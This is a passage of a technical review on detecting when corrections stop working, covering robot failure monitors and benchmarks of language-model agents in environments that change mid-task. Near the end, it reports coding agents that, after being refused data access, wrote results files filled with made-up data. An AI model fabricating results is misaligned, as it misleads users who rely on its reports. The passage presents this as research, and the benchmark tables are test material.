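*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* describes a method that retrains a single model and policy after a change. It builds on DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model to simulate its surroundings and trains the policy mostly inside that simulation. During operation, the model predicts observations and rewards 15 steps ahead. If the average error of either prediction moves more than three standard deviations from its rolling mean, training restarts automatically. The system monitors several measures of learning to decide when to stop training.

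In one test, the researchers halved the gear ratio of a random joint in a simulated walker. The walker was walking again within 10,000 time steps, or about two minutes of simulated time, although it still tripped occasionally. They also cut the speed of the three actuators in one hind leg of a simulated four-legged robot to a third. Over nine runs, the robot took about four minutes on average to regain a stable gait. In another run, the measures of learning never settled and the system aborted the attempt.

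The tests show that detection can trigger useful retraining, and that the system can sometimes detect when retraining has failed. They provide less evidence about detection itself, because the paper describes it as quick but does not measure the delay or the rate of false alarms. Retraining also has to happen on the damaged machine. When the researchers moved a policy from simulation to a real model car, the car crashed into the walls at first, and its driving stabilised after about eight minutes. Such crashes are acceptable for a one-tenth-scale car in a laboratory, but a larger vehicle would need some other way to stay safe while it learned.

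### Alarms based on reward

Anyone who can measure a policy's reward can monitor the policy without a model of the plant. The argument for doing so goes back at least to *The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006). The paper describes a vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles, that ran into a fence its sensors could not detect. It kept trying to drive forward until someone shut it down to keep its motors from burning out. A simple expectation of forward progress might have revealed the problem, even if the vehicle could not identify the obstacle.

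In the metacognitive loop, a system notes that an expectation has failed, assesses the problem and then guides a response into place. A test of the loop used a learner that moved around a grid of 64 squares with a reward in each of two opposite corners. After 10,000 moves, the test changed the rewards, for example by swapping a corner worth 10 points with one worth -10. It covered 22 such changes, with 20 runs of each, and scored the learner by its average reward as a fraction of the best possible.

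| Version of the learner | What triggers a response (after three occurrences) | Response | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; it always keeps learning | None | 0.530 |
| Simple | An unexpected reward, three times in a row | Discard the policy and start again | 0.545 |
| Sensitive | An unexpected reward, a wait three times longer than usual, or average reward down to 85% of the expected level | Discard the policy and start again | 0.546 |
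| Graded | Similar signs, each rated for seriousness | Start again if serious, otherwise explore more for a while | 0.567 |

The overall gains are small because they average over very different cases. Starting again helped a lot after large changes but did harm after small ones, when the old policy was still nearly right. The sensitive version sometimes went through three or four policies in a run that contained only one change. The graded version avoided most of this by responding more mildly to minor problems and waiting 2,000 moves before responding again. According to Anderson and colleagues, monitoring is worthwhile, ignoring the computation it requires, if the number of real detections times the average benefit of responding exceeds the number of false detections times the average harm.

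Their learners were slow to detect changes in places that their policy avoided. When a corner changed from -10 to 10, the learner found out only if a random move took it there. It moved at random 5% of the time, so even from a neighbouring square it had about a one in 80 chance of entering the corner on each move. This is another dormant change, and more exploration is a form of probing. Raising the rate of random moves to 80% for 2,000 moves lowered the overall score to 0.510, but raised the score over the last 2,000 moves of each run from 0.60 to 0.70.

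All of these experiments changed the learner's goal by changing only the rewards. A move to the left still took the learner to the left, so the results don't show how well the triggers would detect a failed correction.

*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) introduced a more rigorous alarm for falling rewards. Rewards within an episode depend on each other and follow a pattern over time, which violates the assumptions of standard tests. The paper's test accounts for this pattern and sets its threshold by resampling past episodes to control the rate of false alarms. In control problems with altered environments, it was more powerful than standard tests, often by orders of magnitude. It needs no access to the policy, so an outside monitor can run it on any system whose rewards it can observe.

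### What each alarm misses

The model car experiments compare the two kinds of alarm directly. When the car moved from simulation to the real track, the error in predicted observations jumped immediately and the reward fell soon after. The researchers later put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce their grip. The reward fell by about 20% as the car slipped in corners, but the average error in predicted observations hardly changed.

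The socks sharply increased the model's error in predicting how fast the car turned, but averaging the error over all the measured variables hid the increase. Suppose a model predicts 25 variables with independent errors that have the same standard deviation. If the error in one variable jumps by 5 standard deviations, the average moves by only 1 of its own standard deviations, well below an alarm threshold of 3. A separate alarm on each variable would catch the jump, but would need stricter thresholds to avoid 25 times as many false alarms. Slow wear could also go undetected, because it would shift the rolling mean along with the error.

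A reward alarm misses faults that the controller masks, unless the reward also penalizes effort. In the earlier example of a constant load and an integral term, the error returns to zero after b halves, while the action doubles from -1 to -2. A reward of -x² would soon return to normal. With a reward of -x² - 0.1u², the effort penalty would rise from 0.1 to 0.4 per step and stay there, though that increase is small compared with the ordinary variation in x². The reward also falls when the wind picks up or the task gets harder, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that a correction has stopped working.

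Prediction alarms can respond before performance suffers, and they can use the relation between a command and its result. But they may also react to harmless changes, and they can't detect a new goal unless the model also predicts rewards. Alegre and colleagues and the continual-learning method both include reward predictions for this reason or a similar one. Neither kind of alarm can detect a dormant change. The reward is often available only in simulation, where the program has complete information about the task. A robot trained to copy demonstrations may have no reward, so its monitor can use only the observations, the actions and the policy's internal computations.

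## Failure monitors for robots trained from demonstrations

To train a robot arm by imitation, a person steers it through a task many times while a computer records the camera images and commands. There is no reward to monitor and no accurate equation for how a rope or a piece of tissue will respond, so engineers build monitors that learn to recognize success from recorded runs.

### Policies that commit to several actions

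The most general imitation policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models. These are networks trained on images and text, then trained further on robot demonstrations so that they convert camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting their failures, VLA policies succeed in up to 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% of attempts at new ones.

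Many of these policies output a chunk of several actions. In the *FailureSpot* tests (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026), a VLA policy called π0 predicted 50 actions at a time, and the robot carried out the first five before the policy received another image. If something changes during those five actions, the robot completes them anyway.

Frequent observation helps only if the policy responds correctly to what it observes. Suppose the controller in the running example plans four actions from a single reading of x = 4. Each push is meant to halve the deviation, so the controller queues -2, -1, -0.5 and -0.25. If the actuator has reversed, these actions raise x to 7.75 before the next reading. A controller that reads x at every step gets evidence of the reversal sooner, but if it keeps applying u = -0.5x, it drives x to 20.25 in the same four steps.

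### Changing the scene during a task

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well fourteen policies cope with a change partway through a simulated task. Each of the benchmark's 8,000 cases pairs two runs with the same starting state and random seed. The second run replays the actions of the first until the gripper comes close to a chosen object, and then the simulator makes one lasting change. Because the two runs are identical up to that point, the difference in success rates between the first and second runs measures the effect of the change.

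The success rates of all fourteen policies fell after a change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Between 20.8% and 56.1% of the runs that had succeeded without the change failed with it. The table gives the range of losses across the policies and the losses of MolmoAct2, which had the highest success rate after a change (66.9%, down from 80.3%).

| Type of change | Loss across 14 policies, in points | Loss for MolmoAct2 |
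|---|---|---|
| The target or its destination moves | 21.2 to 52.4 | 26.6 |
| The camera moves, or its images become noisy | 13.3 to 49.7 | 19.3 |
| Lighting, colours or clutter change | 1.2 to 16.2 | 4.6 |
| An obstacle appears | 1.8 to 8.3 | 1.8 |

The corrective action still works after any of these changes, because none of them weakens the arm or alters what a command does. But the policy has to aim the action somewhere else or guide it using unfamiliar images. The benchmark also scores task success, not detection, so a failed run doesn't show that the policy failed to detect the change.

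In a further experiment with the camera, a policy called X-VLA succeeded in 68.2% of cases with the original view, 12.4% when the camera moved during the task, and 1.3% when the camera was in its new position from the start. Its main problem was therefore the new view itself, and noticing the move sooner would hardly have helped. Another policy, HiMem-WAM, succeeded in about 72.5% of cases whether or not the camera moved.

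The timing of the camera move mattered in some cases. Across three policies and 3,000 camera cases, 84 runs failed when the camera moved midway, although the same policy succeeded with either view from the start. In 13 of these 84 runs, the robot carried out no outdated actions after the change, so outdated actions can't explain every failure.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how many actions four of the policies carried out between observations. In all 18 settings, success was still 11.1 to 23.0 percentage points lower with a change than without. X-VLA did worst when it observed most often. After a change, it succeeded 10.8% of the time with a new image every 2 actions and 39.2% with one every 16. The interval also set the length of X-VLA's chunks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of observing more often.

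One partial remedy was to clean noisy images before X-VLA received them. The success rate after the noise began rose from 40.7% to 47.7% with a filter that first checked whether an image needed cleaning, and to 47.3% when every image was cleaned. Compensating for the noise therefore provided most of the benefit without detecting it.

### Setting the threshold from successful runs

A runtime monitor can base its score on the policy's internal features, the uncertainty of its actions, or a world model, which predicts what the camera should show next. This last approach is related to the learned-dynamics detectors tested on the lunar lander. Staging failures can damage a robot, and nobody can list every possible failure in advance, so many developers set the threshold for flagging a failure from successful runs alone, usually with conformal prediction.

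A simple version appears in a paper on surgical robots by Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. An engineer collects N successful runs, records the highest score in each, and sorts these peaks from lowest to highest. The threshold is the peak at position

(N + 1) × (1 - α), rounded up

where α is the acceptable rate of false alarms. With 19 runs and α = 0.05, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 peaks.

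This works because a new successful run under the same conditions is no more likely to have the highest peak than any of the other 19. The chance that it exceeds all of them, and so triggers a false alarm, is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds however the scores are distributed, as long as the order of the 20 runs carries no information, a condition statisticians call exchangeability.

The guarantee limits false alarms on successful runs that resemble the calibration runs. It holds on average over possible sets of calibration runs, so the threshold from a particular set can have a higher false-alarm rate. With 19 runs, there is a 13.5% chance (0.9 to the power of 19) that the true rate is above 10%. Small sets also can't guarantee very low rates. With ten runs, the lowest rate that can be guaranteed is 1 in 11, or about 9%. If two cameras each have their own alarm at the 5% level, as many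 as 10% of successful runs may trigger at least one.

The argument doesn't involve failed runs. A monitor that scored every run at random would have the same guarantee but would catch only about 5% of failures. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this limit for their own monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, and explain that a guarantee about failures would require failure data.

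The guarantee also no longer holds when the environment changes. Suppose a monitor uses the size of x in the running example as its score, and the noise variance rises from 1 to 1.71 while the actuator stays healthy. Deviations grow by about 31%. If a run contains 100 independent readings, a threshold that used to flag 5% of healthy runs now flags about 55%. A change can also lower the scores, so that the monitor misses failures it would have caught before.

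### Scores from the policy's features and actions

The detector in *SAFE* uses the output of a VLA policy's last internal layer as its features. In a plot of these features for one policy, those from failing runs gathered in the same region even when the tasks were different. *SAFE* trains small networks on successful and failed runs to turn the features into a failure score. Training needs only a success or failure label for each run, and computing the score takes less than a millisecond.

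In simulation, the better of the detector's two versions had an average AUROC of 0.78 on tasks it hadn't been trained on, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. Scores based on the policy's confidence in its own output had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.62. The researchers also tested a Franka robot arm on 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each, and *SAFE* again reports the highest AUROC for one of its versions. In some examples, the alarm came after the policy froze or an object slipped out of the gripper. In others, the robot missed its grasp but still went through the motion of placing the object.

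One version of the detector adds up its scores over a run, which can be misleading. Römer and colleagues found that a different kind of accumulated score detected failed runs mainly because they lasted longer. The other version of the detector doesn't add up its scores and did almost as well (0.77), which suggests that duration doesn't fully explain the results. However, that version has memory, so it could also have learned to track elapsed time.

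Römer and colleagues' own monitor, FIPER, combines two scores. The first measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. A network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on images from successful runs, and its errors grow on unfamiliar images. The second measures the policy's uncertainty by sampling many possible action chunks for the same image and computing how widely they scatter. Two tight clusters, such as one for passing an obstacle on the left and one for passing it on the right, count as less uncertain than a broad spread. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are high over a short period.

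The tests covered three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). Some runs used altered objects or starting positions. The table averages the results over all five tasks and target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%. The last column gives the average alarm time in detected failures, as a share of the maximum run length.

| Alarm rule | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged | Time of alarm |
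|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores, threshold with the conformal guarantee | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores, threshold without the guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score, constant threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The paper's main results use the threshold without the guarantee, which gave the best balance between accuracy and speed on these same tasks. Even the threshold with the guarantee flagged more successful runs than its target allowed, probably in part because some of those runs took place under altered conditions. On the real robots, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged) was 85% for the rope and 96% for the chair. The alarm times don't show the lead time, because the table doesn't include when each run began to go wrong.

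### When the failure begins

Ma and colleagues recorded 500 simulated runs for each of three VLA policies and marked by hand when the robot first clearly deviated from its task. *SAFE* gives every step of a failed run the same label, even the early steps before anything goes wrong. FailureSpot instead starts with rough labels derived from the policy's actions, then refines its detector with hand-labelled steps from about 15% of the runs.

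On unfamiliar tasks, the main version separated failing steps from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.91 for π0, 0.86 for a related policy, π0-FAST, and only 0.63 for a third policy, OpenVLA. At its most accurate threshold, the average alarm came before the average labelled onset of failure. This could mean early warning or that some alarms were premature, because every step before the onset was labelled normal. None of the experiments used a real robot.

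*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a less laborious approach. Its detector is trained with whole-run labels to score the most suspicious step of a failed run higher than the most suspicious step of a successful one. In tests that included a real xArm 6 arm, alarms came close to the hand-labelled onset of failure, although the detector was not given those onset labels.

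In one type of failure in *FailureSpot*, the robot repeats similar actions, such as grasping at an object, without making progress. This closely resembles a correction that has stopped working. It was common with π0, whereas π0-FAST more often swung about and OpenVLA tended to stop moving. A monitor that looks for erratic actions may rate a repeated useless grasp as normal because the robot is behaving consistently. The rough labels in *FailureSpot* are higher when movements are inconsistent or large. A detector trained only on these labels had an average AUROC of 0.34 to 0.42 for π0, worse than chance, but 0.71 to 0.74 for π0-FAST, plausibly because the two policies fail in different ways. FIPER could have the same weakness, since it raises an alarm only when uncertainty is high and the images are unfamiliar.

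### Calibration in altered conditions

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested *SAFE*'s approach on a real Franka arm with new objects and tasks, clutter, and different lighting and starting positions. It measured performance with F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. For π0, the detector scored 0.41, while declaring every run a failure would have scored 0.73.

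They then added deliberately altered runs, with distracting objects or reworded instructions, to the training and calibration data. This raised the F1 score to 0.54 for π0, still below the trivial rule's 0.73, and from 0.75 to 0.81 for π0-FAST, above the trivial rule's 0.77. A monitor that always raises an alarm gets a high F1 score when failures are common, and the trivial rule's 0.73 implies that about 58% of the π0 runs failed. Such a monitor would be useless in practice because it would stop every run. The comparison still shows how poorly a detector can transfer to new conditions, even though the added data helped.

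The improvement depends on anticipating the right kinds of change, and Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that performance may still fall under others. They also acknowledge that the altered runs don't restore the formal guarantee. The real-robot calibration was small, with 14 ordinary and 9 altered successful runs for π0.

### Comparing the scene with what should have happened

Many unfamiliar events are harmless, such as a person walking past in the background. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) presents FIDeL, a monitor that uses two stages to avoid stopping the robot for such events. It first compares each region of the camera image with the closest moment in recorded demonstrations. If enough regions look unusual, a vision-language model classifies the anomaly as harmless or as a threat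 to the task, using the camera image, the matching demonstration image, a map of the unusual regions and a description of the task.

The tests used data from real robots. A person steered the arm in ten household and industrial tasks, and a trained policy did the soldering. The complete system detected 85.8% of failures and correctly passed 74.8% of the other observations. These rates apply to single observations, so a robot that stopped at every alarm could be interrupted often during a successful run. The second stage removed many false alarms but also dismissed some real failures. FIDeL does not model the order of events, so it can also miss errors such as pressing the right buttons in the wrong order.

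The surgical-robot monitor uses a world model that receives four recent images, in compressed form, and the next four commands, and learns which images normally follow. The monitor then scores how improbable the actual result is. It computes the score by running the model backwards, which turns ordinary results into values near the centre of a bell curve and improbable ones into values far from it. This score is a learned counterpart of the residual in the running example.

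Huang and colleagues tested the monitor on four tasks. Two, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, were simulated. The other two, pulling back tissue and inserting a shunt, used a real research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. Of the 320 failures, 90 occurred naturally and the researchers caused the other 230, for example by opening the gripper, moving the tissue or freezing the camera. With images from the wrist camera, the main model detected 95.6% of failures and flagged 2.5% of successful runs. Across four separately trained models, the averages were 93.4% and 4.7%. Alarms came quickly, on average 0.98 seconds after the failure began, not counting the failures that the monitor missed.

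### Anomalies, task failures and ineffective corrections

An alarm may mean that a run looks unusual, that the task will fail, or that a command no longer has its usual effect. Any of these can occur without the others. An unfamiliar coffee cup on the table makes a run look unusual but may not affect the task. A robot can fail its task by picking up the wrong bowl even though its arm responds normally to commands. A policy that compensates for a weak joint may complete the task without looking unusual, and most of these studies would count an alarm in that case as false.

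| Study | What it counts as a correct alarm | Does the score compare commands with their results? |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | The run ends in failure | Not explicitly |
| Römer and colleagues | The run ends in failure | No; it uses images and proposed actions |
| Rajaprakash and colleagues | The run ends in failure | Not explicitly |
| Ma and colleagues | The robot has stopped making progress | Not explicitly |
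| Rolland and colleagues | An anomaly in one test, a failure in another | No; it uses images |
| Huang and colleagues | A natural or deliberately caused failure | Yes |

Only the surgical monitor was built to relate commands to what follows them. In some of its test runs, the researchers directly changed control effectiveness by altering how far the instrument moved for a given command and making movement along one axis affect another. The overall detection rate of 95.6% covers this and 19 other kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how often the monitor detected altered commands. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause, because blood on the lens can raise the same score as an instrument that moves too little.

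Researchers could measure whether a monitor detects an ineffective correction by pairing runs, as LIBERO-MAX does, and halving one joint's response in the second run. They would have to label each run by whether the joint's response was halved, regardless of whether the task succeeded, so that an alarm counted as correct even when the robot compensated and completed the task.

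## Experiments with language-model agents in environments that change

Researchers can make the same kind of paired comparison with language-model agents by changing something partway through a task and running the task again without the change. Before each tool call (a command to a software tool), the model receives a conversation that contains its earlier calls and their results, and it can detect a tool failure only from that text. These tasks usually have no set point or measured error, so a correction here means any call, change of plan or message that the agent produces because an earlier result fell short of what the task required.

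*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) describes three kinds of failure, each with a different, clear best response. If a server is temporarily unavailable, the agent should repeat the call. If an edit fails because a required field is empty, it should change the call. If the server refuses access because the agent lacks permission, no further call will help, and the agent should stop and tell the user. Repeating a call therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has missed a problem.

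All three of these failures produce an error message. A change is harder to notice when every call still runs without an error but the same choice no longer has the same result.

### A hidden rule that changes without notice

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) contains 256 tasks built around this harder case. In one of them, the agent plans production in a factory. For each work order it chooses one of four interventions, from leaving the sequence alone to moving the order to other machines. The agent receives eight numbers about the order, such as the remaining labour hours. A hidden rule combines only three of them into a score, which determines how many points each intervention earns. The rule might add the three numbers together, require all of them to meet a condition, require only one to do so, or check them in order of priority. The agent knows these four possibilities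 but not which one applies.

Each episode has 12 batches of eight orders. Before each batch, the agent can probe the rule by making up as many as 16 test cases and finding out what all four interventions would earn, without losing points. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. A different number replaces one of the three factors, and the effect of another factor reverses, so that high values that called for a stronger intervention now call for a weaker one, or the other way round. This reversal is the closest counterpart here to b changing sign in the running example.

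The agents' instructions said that the rule might change, but only after a batch, and that a marked drop in points could be a sign of this. But they also discouraged redundant tests, such as repeating the same case, and repeating an old case is the most direct way to check for a change. The results contain no noise, so if a single old case now earns different points, the rule must have changed. The researchers chose changes that gave between a quarter and three quarters of typical cases a different best intervention. Even if only a quarter were affected, 16 old cases picked at random would all keep their best intervention only about 1% of the time.

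The main score, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for near-best choices. Random choices score 0 on average and perfect ones 100%. To measure whether each model recognized the change, the researchers asked it to list the relevant factors and their directions just before the change and again at the end of the episode. They compared the differences between the two lists with the three actual changes, which were one factor removed, one added and one reversed. The recognition score combines the share of these changes that the model found with the share of its reported changes that were real.

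| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Recognition of the change | Different test cases used | Episodes with identical lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3% | 63.7% | 88 | 12% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 47.6% | 99 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 44.5% | 113 | 29% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 25.9% | 42 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 10.0% | 23 | 66% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 10.3% | 13 | 44% |
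| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 13.8% | 8 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 6.3% | 5 | 33% |

Across all eight models, the two lists were identical in 36.3% of the episodes in which the model completed both, even though the rule had changed every time. Two different lists don't show that a model detected the change. Llama-3.1-8B gave a different list in two thirds of its episodes but recognised almost nothing, probably because its answers were mostly guesses to begin with.

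The lists measure diagnosis more than detection, because an agent could notice that its points had fallen without being able to tell which factor was responsible. Nobody asked the models whether the rule had changed, so there is no detection rate, detection delay or false-alarm rate.

The researchers also ran most of the models on episodes without a change. GPT-6 Sol used 57 different test cases in those episodes and 99 in the ones with a change, and only about 7 of the extra 42 repeated earlier cases. Something in the changed episodes evidently made it investigate. GPT-6 Luna used 21 test cases without a change and 23 with one, so the amount of testing it did barely differed.

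### What the change cost

Six of the eight models had learned enough for the change to reduce their accuracy, which fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch afterward. In the last two batches, each of the six was still 6.9 to 19.2 points below its earlier level.

The damage looks smaller when averaged over a whole episode. The six models in the main comparison scored an average of 6.2 points higher without the change, or 5.3 points higher if a seventh model is included. Without the change, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash improved by 14.7 points and Qwen3.8-27B by 12.9, while the weakest models improved very little. Gemini-3.8-Flash, the best performer, was not included in this comparison.

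GPT-6 Sol gained only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues attribute the small gain to Sol already scoring close to its limit for an unchanging rule. That may be right, but Sol's accuracy also dropped after the change, and the explanation doesn't show where it made up the lost points. Sol's equal scores don't mean that it failed to notice the change or that the change did no harm, since it ran many more tests to get them.

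### What happens when the history is hidden

The main experiment also limits what the agent can remember. After each batch, the program deletes the orders and the agent's choices from the conversation, leaving only the points for each order and the results of the agent's own tests. For example, the agent might see that one order earned 0.59 points and another lost 0.31, but not what those orders were or what it chose.

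An agent with the full history can run a residual test by checking whether its rule would have predicted each result. With only the points, it has something like a reward alarm, so it can tell that performance has fallen but has to run new tests to find out why. The researchers hid the history on purpose to measure how well agents collect their own evidence. Agents in ordinary use often keep a record of what they did, so these scores probably understate how well the same models would do with their usual logs.

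When the researchers left the history in place, accuracy rose by an average of 9.4 points across the same six models, but the models did not get correspondingly better at recognizing the change.

| Model | Accuracy, history hidden | Accuracy, history kept | Recognition, history hidden | Recognition, history kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 66.6% | 47.6% | 44.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 70.3% | 44.5% | 43.7% |
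| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 33.8% | 25.9% | 13.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 51.5% | 10.0% | 9.9% |

Luna improved by 16 points but remained just as poor at identifying what had changed. It compensated for the change without diagnosing it, like the robots that walk on a weakened joint without reporting it. Qwen3.8-27B got worse. It cut its tests from 42 to 17 and almost stopped repeating old ones, which suggests that it relied on records that the change had made out of date.

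When the agents had to run a minimum number of tests before every batch, their accuracy fell by 2.0 points on average. But recognition rose for the four models in the table above, most of all for Qwen3.8-27B, from 25.9% to 38.7%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agents choose uninformative tests, although they did not measure test quality directly.

### Reversals are harder to recognise than replacements

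The models found 33.5% of the removed and added factors but only 10.8% of the reversals. Even Gemini-3.8-Flash found 27.7% of the reversals, compared with 73.6% of the replacements. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a model gets credit for a reversal only if it identifies the right direction both before and after the change.

In one factory episode, GPT-6 Sol had clear evidence that the correct response to a rising production rate had reversed, but did not use it. Before the change, a rising rate on the assigned line called for a weaker intervention, and Sol correctly reported this. After the change, a rising rate called for a stronger one. Sol then ran two tests that were identical except that the production rate was falling slightly in one and rising slightly in the other. The second-strongest intervention lost 0.08 points with the falling rate and earned 0.12 with the rising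 rate, while the weaker options were less valuable with the rising rate.

Sol's next batch included an order on a line whose production rate was falling steeply. Sol chose the strongest intervention, which would have made sense under the old direction, and lost 0.33 points. A much milder one would have earned 0.5. At the end of the episode, Sol had correctly identified the replacement factor but still listed the old direction for the production rate.

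Agents tended to recognise more of the change in episodes where they repeated more of their old tests, with a correlation of 0.59 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.66 for Qwen3.8-27B. These correlations don't prove that repeating tests helps, because an agent that already suspects a change has more reason to repeat them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated the most tests, about 16 per episode compared with Gemini's 10, but recognised less of the change than Gemini did.

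### Plans that stop working partway through

In AdaExploreBench, the agent repeatedly makes the same kind of decision. Real agents more often carry out a plan with several steps, and a change can make the remaining steps useless. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 227 simulated tasks in which the environment changes when the agent reaches a certain point or after a certain amount of time.

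In one example, the agent has to send insulin to a clinic by refrigerated vehicle. After the vehicle leaves, an emergency shortens the clinic's opening hours, and the delivery has to arrive by 10 a.m. instead of 5 p.m. The agent can see the new hours if it looks them up again. It then has to cancel the first delivery and send a faster vehicle. In 30 of the 227 tasks, the change makes the goal impossible, and the correct response is to recognise this and tell the user.

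Automatic checks of the final state determine whether the agent has completed a possible task. For impossible tasks, another language model judges the transcript. The table gives the share of tasks that each selected model completed, averaged over three runs. The last two rows show a small model before and after training on similar tasks.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
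| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8% | 31.3% | 23.7% | 52.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9% | 29.9% | 24.3% | 52.2% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.6% | 27.9% | 15.8% | 63.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.7% | 13.4% | 7.3% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.3% | 9.5% | 2.8% | 10.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on similar tasks | 29.1% | 19.9% | 14.1% | 64.4% | 27.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score of any model tested. Even when the researchers gave models eight attempts at each task and required only one success, the best result stayed below 50%. Four models also attempted versions of the tasks without the changes. All four did better on those, but they ranked in a different order, so performance in a stable environment was a poor guide to performance in a changing one.

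Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found three recurring mistakes:

- Some agents continued to act on an outdated state. One kept retrying a route after a blockage had closed it.
- Others responded to the failure but got its cause wrong. One treated a regulatory restriction as a technical fault and tried to fix it as such.
- Others made a sensible correction and never checked the outcome. One moved resources to where they were needed but did not confirm that they covered the full demand.

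These mistakes correspond roughly to failures of detection, diagnosis and response, but the paper doesn't report how common each one was. A score of 35% therefore doesn't show how often the agent missed a change and how often it noticed one but handled it badly. Many of the changes also show up as an error or an unexpected result from a tool.

The scores may not hold for newer models, because the strongest models in this test, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are both older than GPT-6 Sol. Newer models can still make the three mistakes, as Sol's use of an outdated direction in the factory shows, though perhaps at a different rate.

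### How an error message reaches the model

It is difficult to tell from behaviour alone whether the agent that kept retrying a closed route had taken in the error. Woo and colleagues show why in an experiment that kept the content of an error the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading commercial models.

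Agents normally receive an error as the result of the failed call. When a temporary failure was reported this way, five of six models retried the call in at most 37% of cases, although retrying was the right response. When the researchers instead deleted the failed call and described the error in a note in the user's message, the same five models almost always chose the right action for temporary and fixable errors. Adding a sentence of advice to the original error also helped most models.

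But the note could also stop models from giving up when they should. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of permanent errors in their normal form. When the researchers deleted the failed call and described the error in a note, the model stopped only 2% of the time, even though the note stated that retrying would not help. When they kept the failed call and put the same note after it in a new user turn, the model stopped 100% of the time. It had the information in all three cases, so a useless retry can come from the structure of the conversation and doesn't by itself show that the model failed to detect the error.

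The researchers built this last form into the software that runs the models and tested it on six code repositories, using a coding agent with two different models. The agent had to download data, write it to a file and run some tests. In one version, the data service refused access. With the addition, the agent made a single request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent averaged 7.7 requests with the smaller model and reported the problem in 67% of runs; with the larger model, it averaged 3.8 requests and reported the problem in 50%. In a third of these runs with the smaller model and half with the larger, the agent wrote a results file with made-up data.

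The samples are small, and because the note includes advice on what to do next, the results don't measure unaided diagnosis. On a larger set of tool-use tasks, the addition raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on another benchmark, which scored the final state of long tasks. The addition can respond only to errors it recognises, and its rules supplied the right advice for 29.8% of the explicit errors in the tool-use set. It has no error message to move when the environment changes but every call still succeeds.

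### Action loops in a mechanical puzzle

In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) studied repetition when there are no error messages. Their puzzle has four sliding or turning parts, and the position of each part determines which of the others can move. The agent chooses one part at a time and has 20 moves to free the target part. It has to work out how the parts constrain each other by seeing which ones move and which don't.

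In simulation, GPT-4o solved the puzzle in only 23.3% of trials when it received a perfect description of the parts after each move. The researchers then randomly reversed some of the reported outcomes, so that a part that had moved could be reported as not having moved, or the reverse. The success rate rose to about two thirds when 40% of the reports were false, and fell again when more were false.

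False reports probably helped by breaking up repetition. Zenkri and Brock counted an action loop whenever a sequence of at least three moves occurred twice in a trial. Loops were less common at the noise level where success was highest, and conditions with more loops tended to have lower success rates (a correlation of -0.69). A false report may push an agent out of an unsuccessful routine, much as random exploration would.

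Some of this correlation could run the other way, because a failed trial lasts for all 20 moves, which gives a sequence more chances to occur twice. The connections between the parts also never change, so the experiment shows that agents persist with moves that don't help, but it can't show whether they miss a change. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and so is o1, which Zenkri and Brock used with a real robot. In their experiment, o1 solved the puzzle in 80% of trials whether it received camera images or a perfect description, but it took longer with the perfect description. A simple strategy modelled on human behaviour solved every trial.

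### Training agents not to repeat failures

Imitation teaches a model what an expert did, but not which alternatives would have been mistakes. *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds an earlier stage to teach this. At each point in an expert's run, the method pairs the expert's action with one the untrained model would have chosen and shows the model both in random order. The model gets a reward for picking the expert's action, with no constraint on how it reasons about the choice. Ordinary imitation comes next, optionally followed by reinforcement learning.

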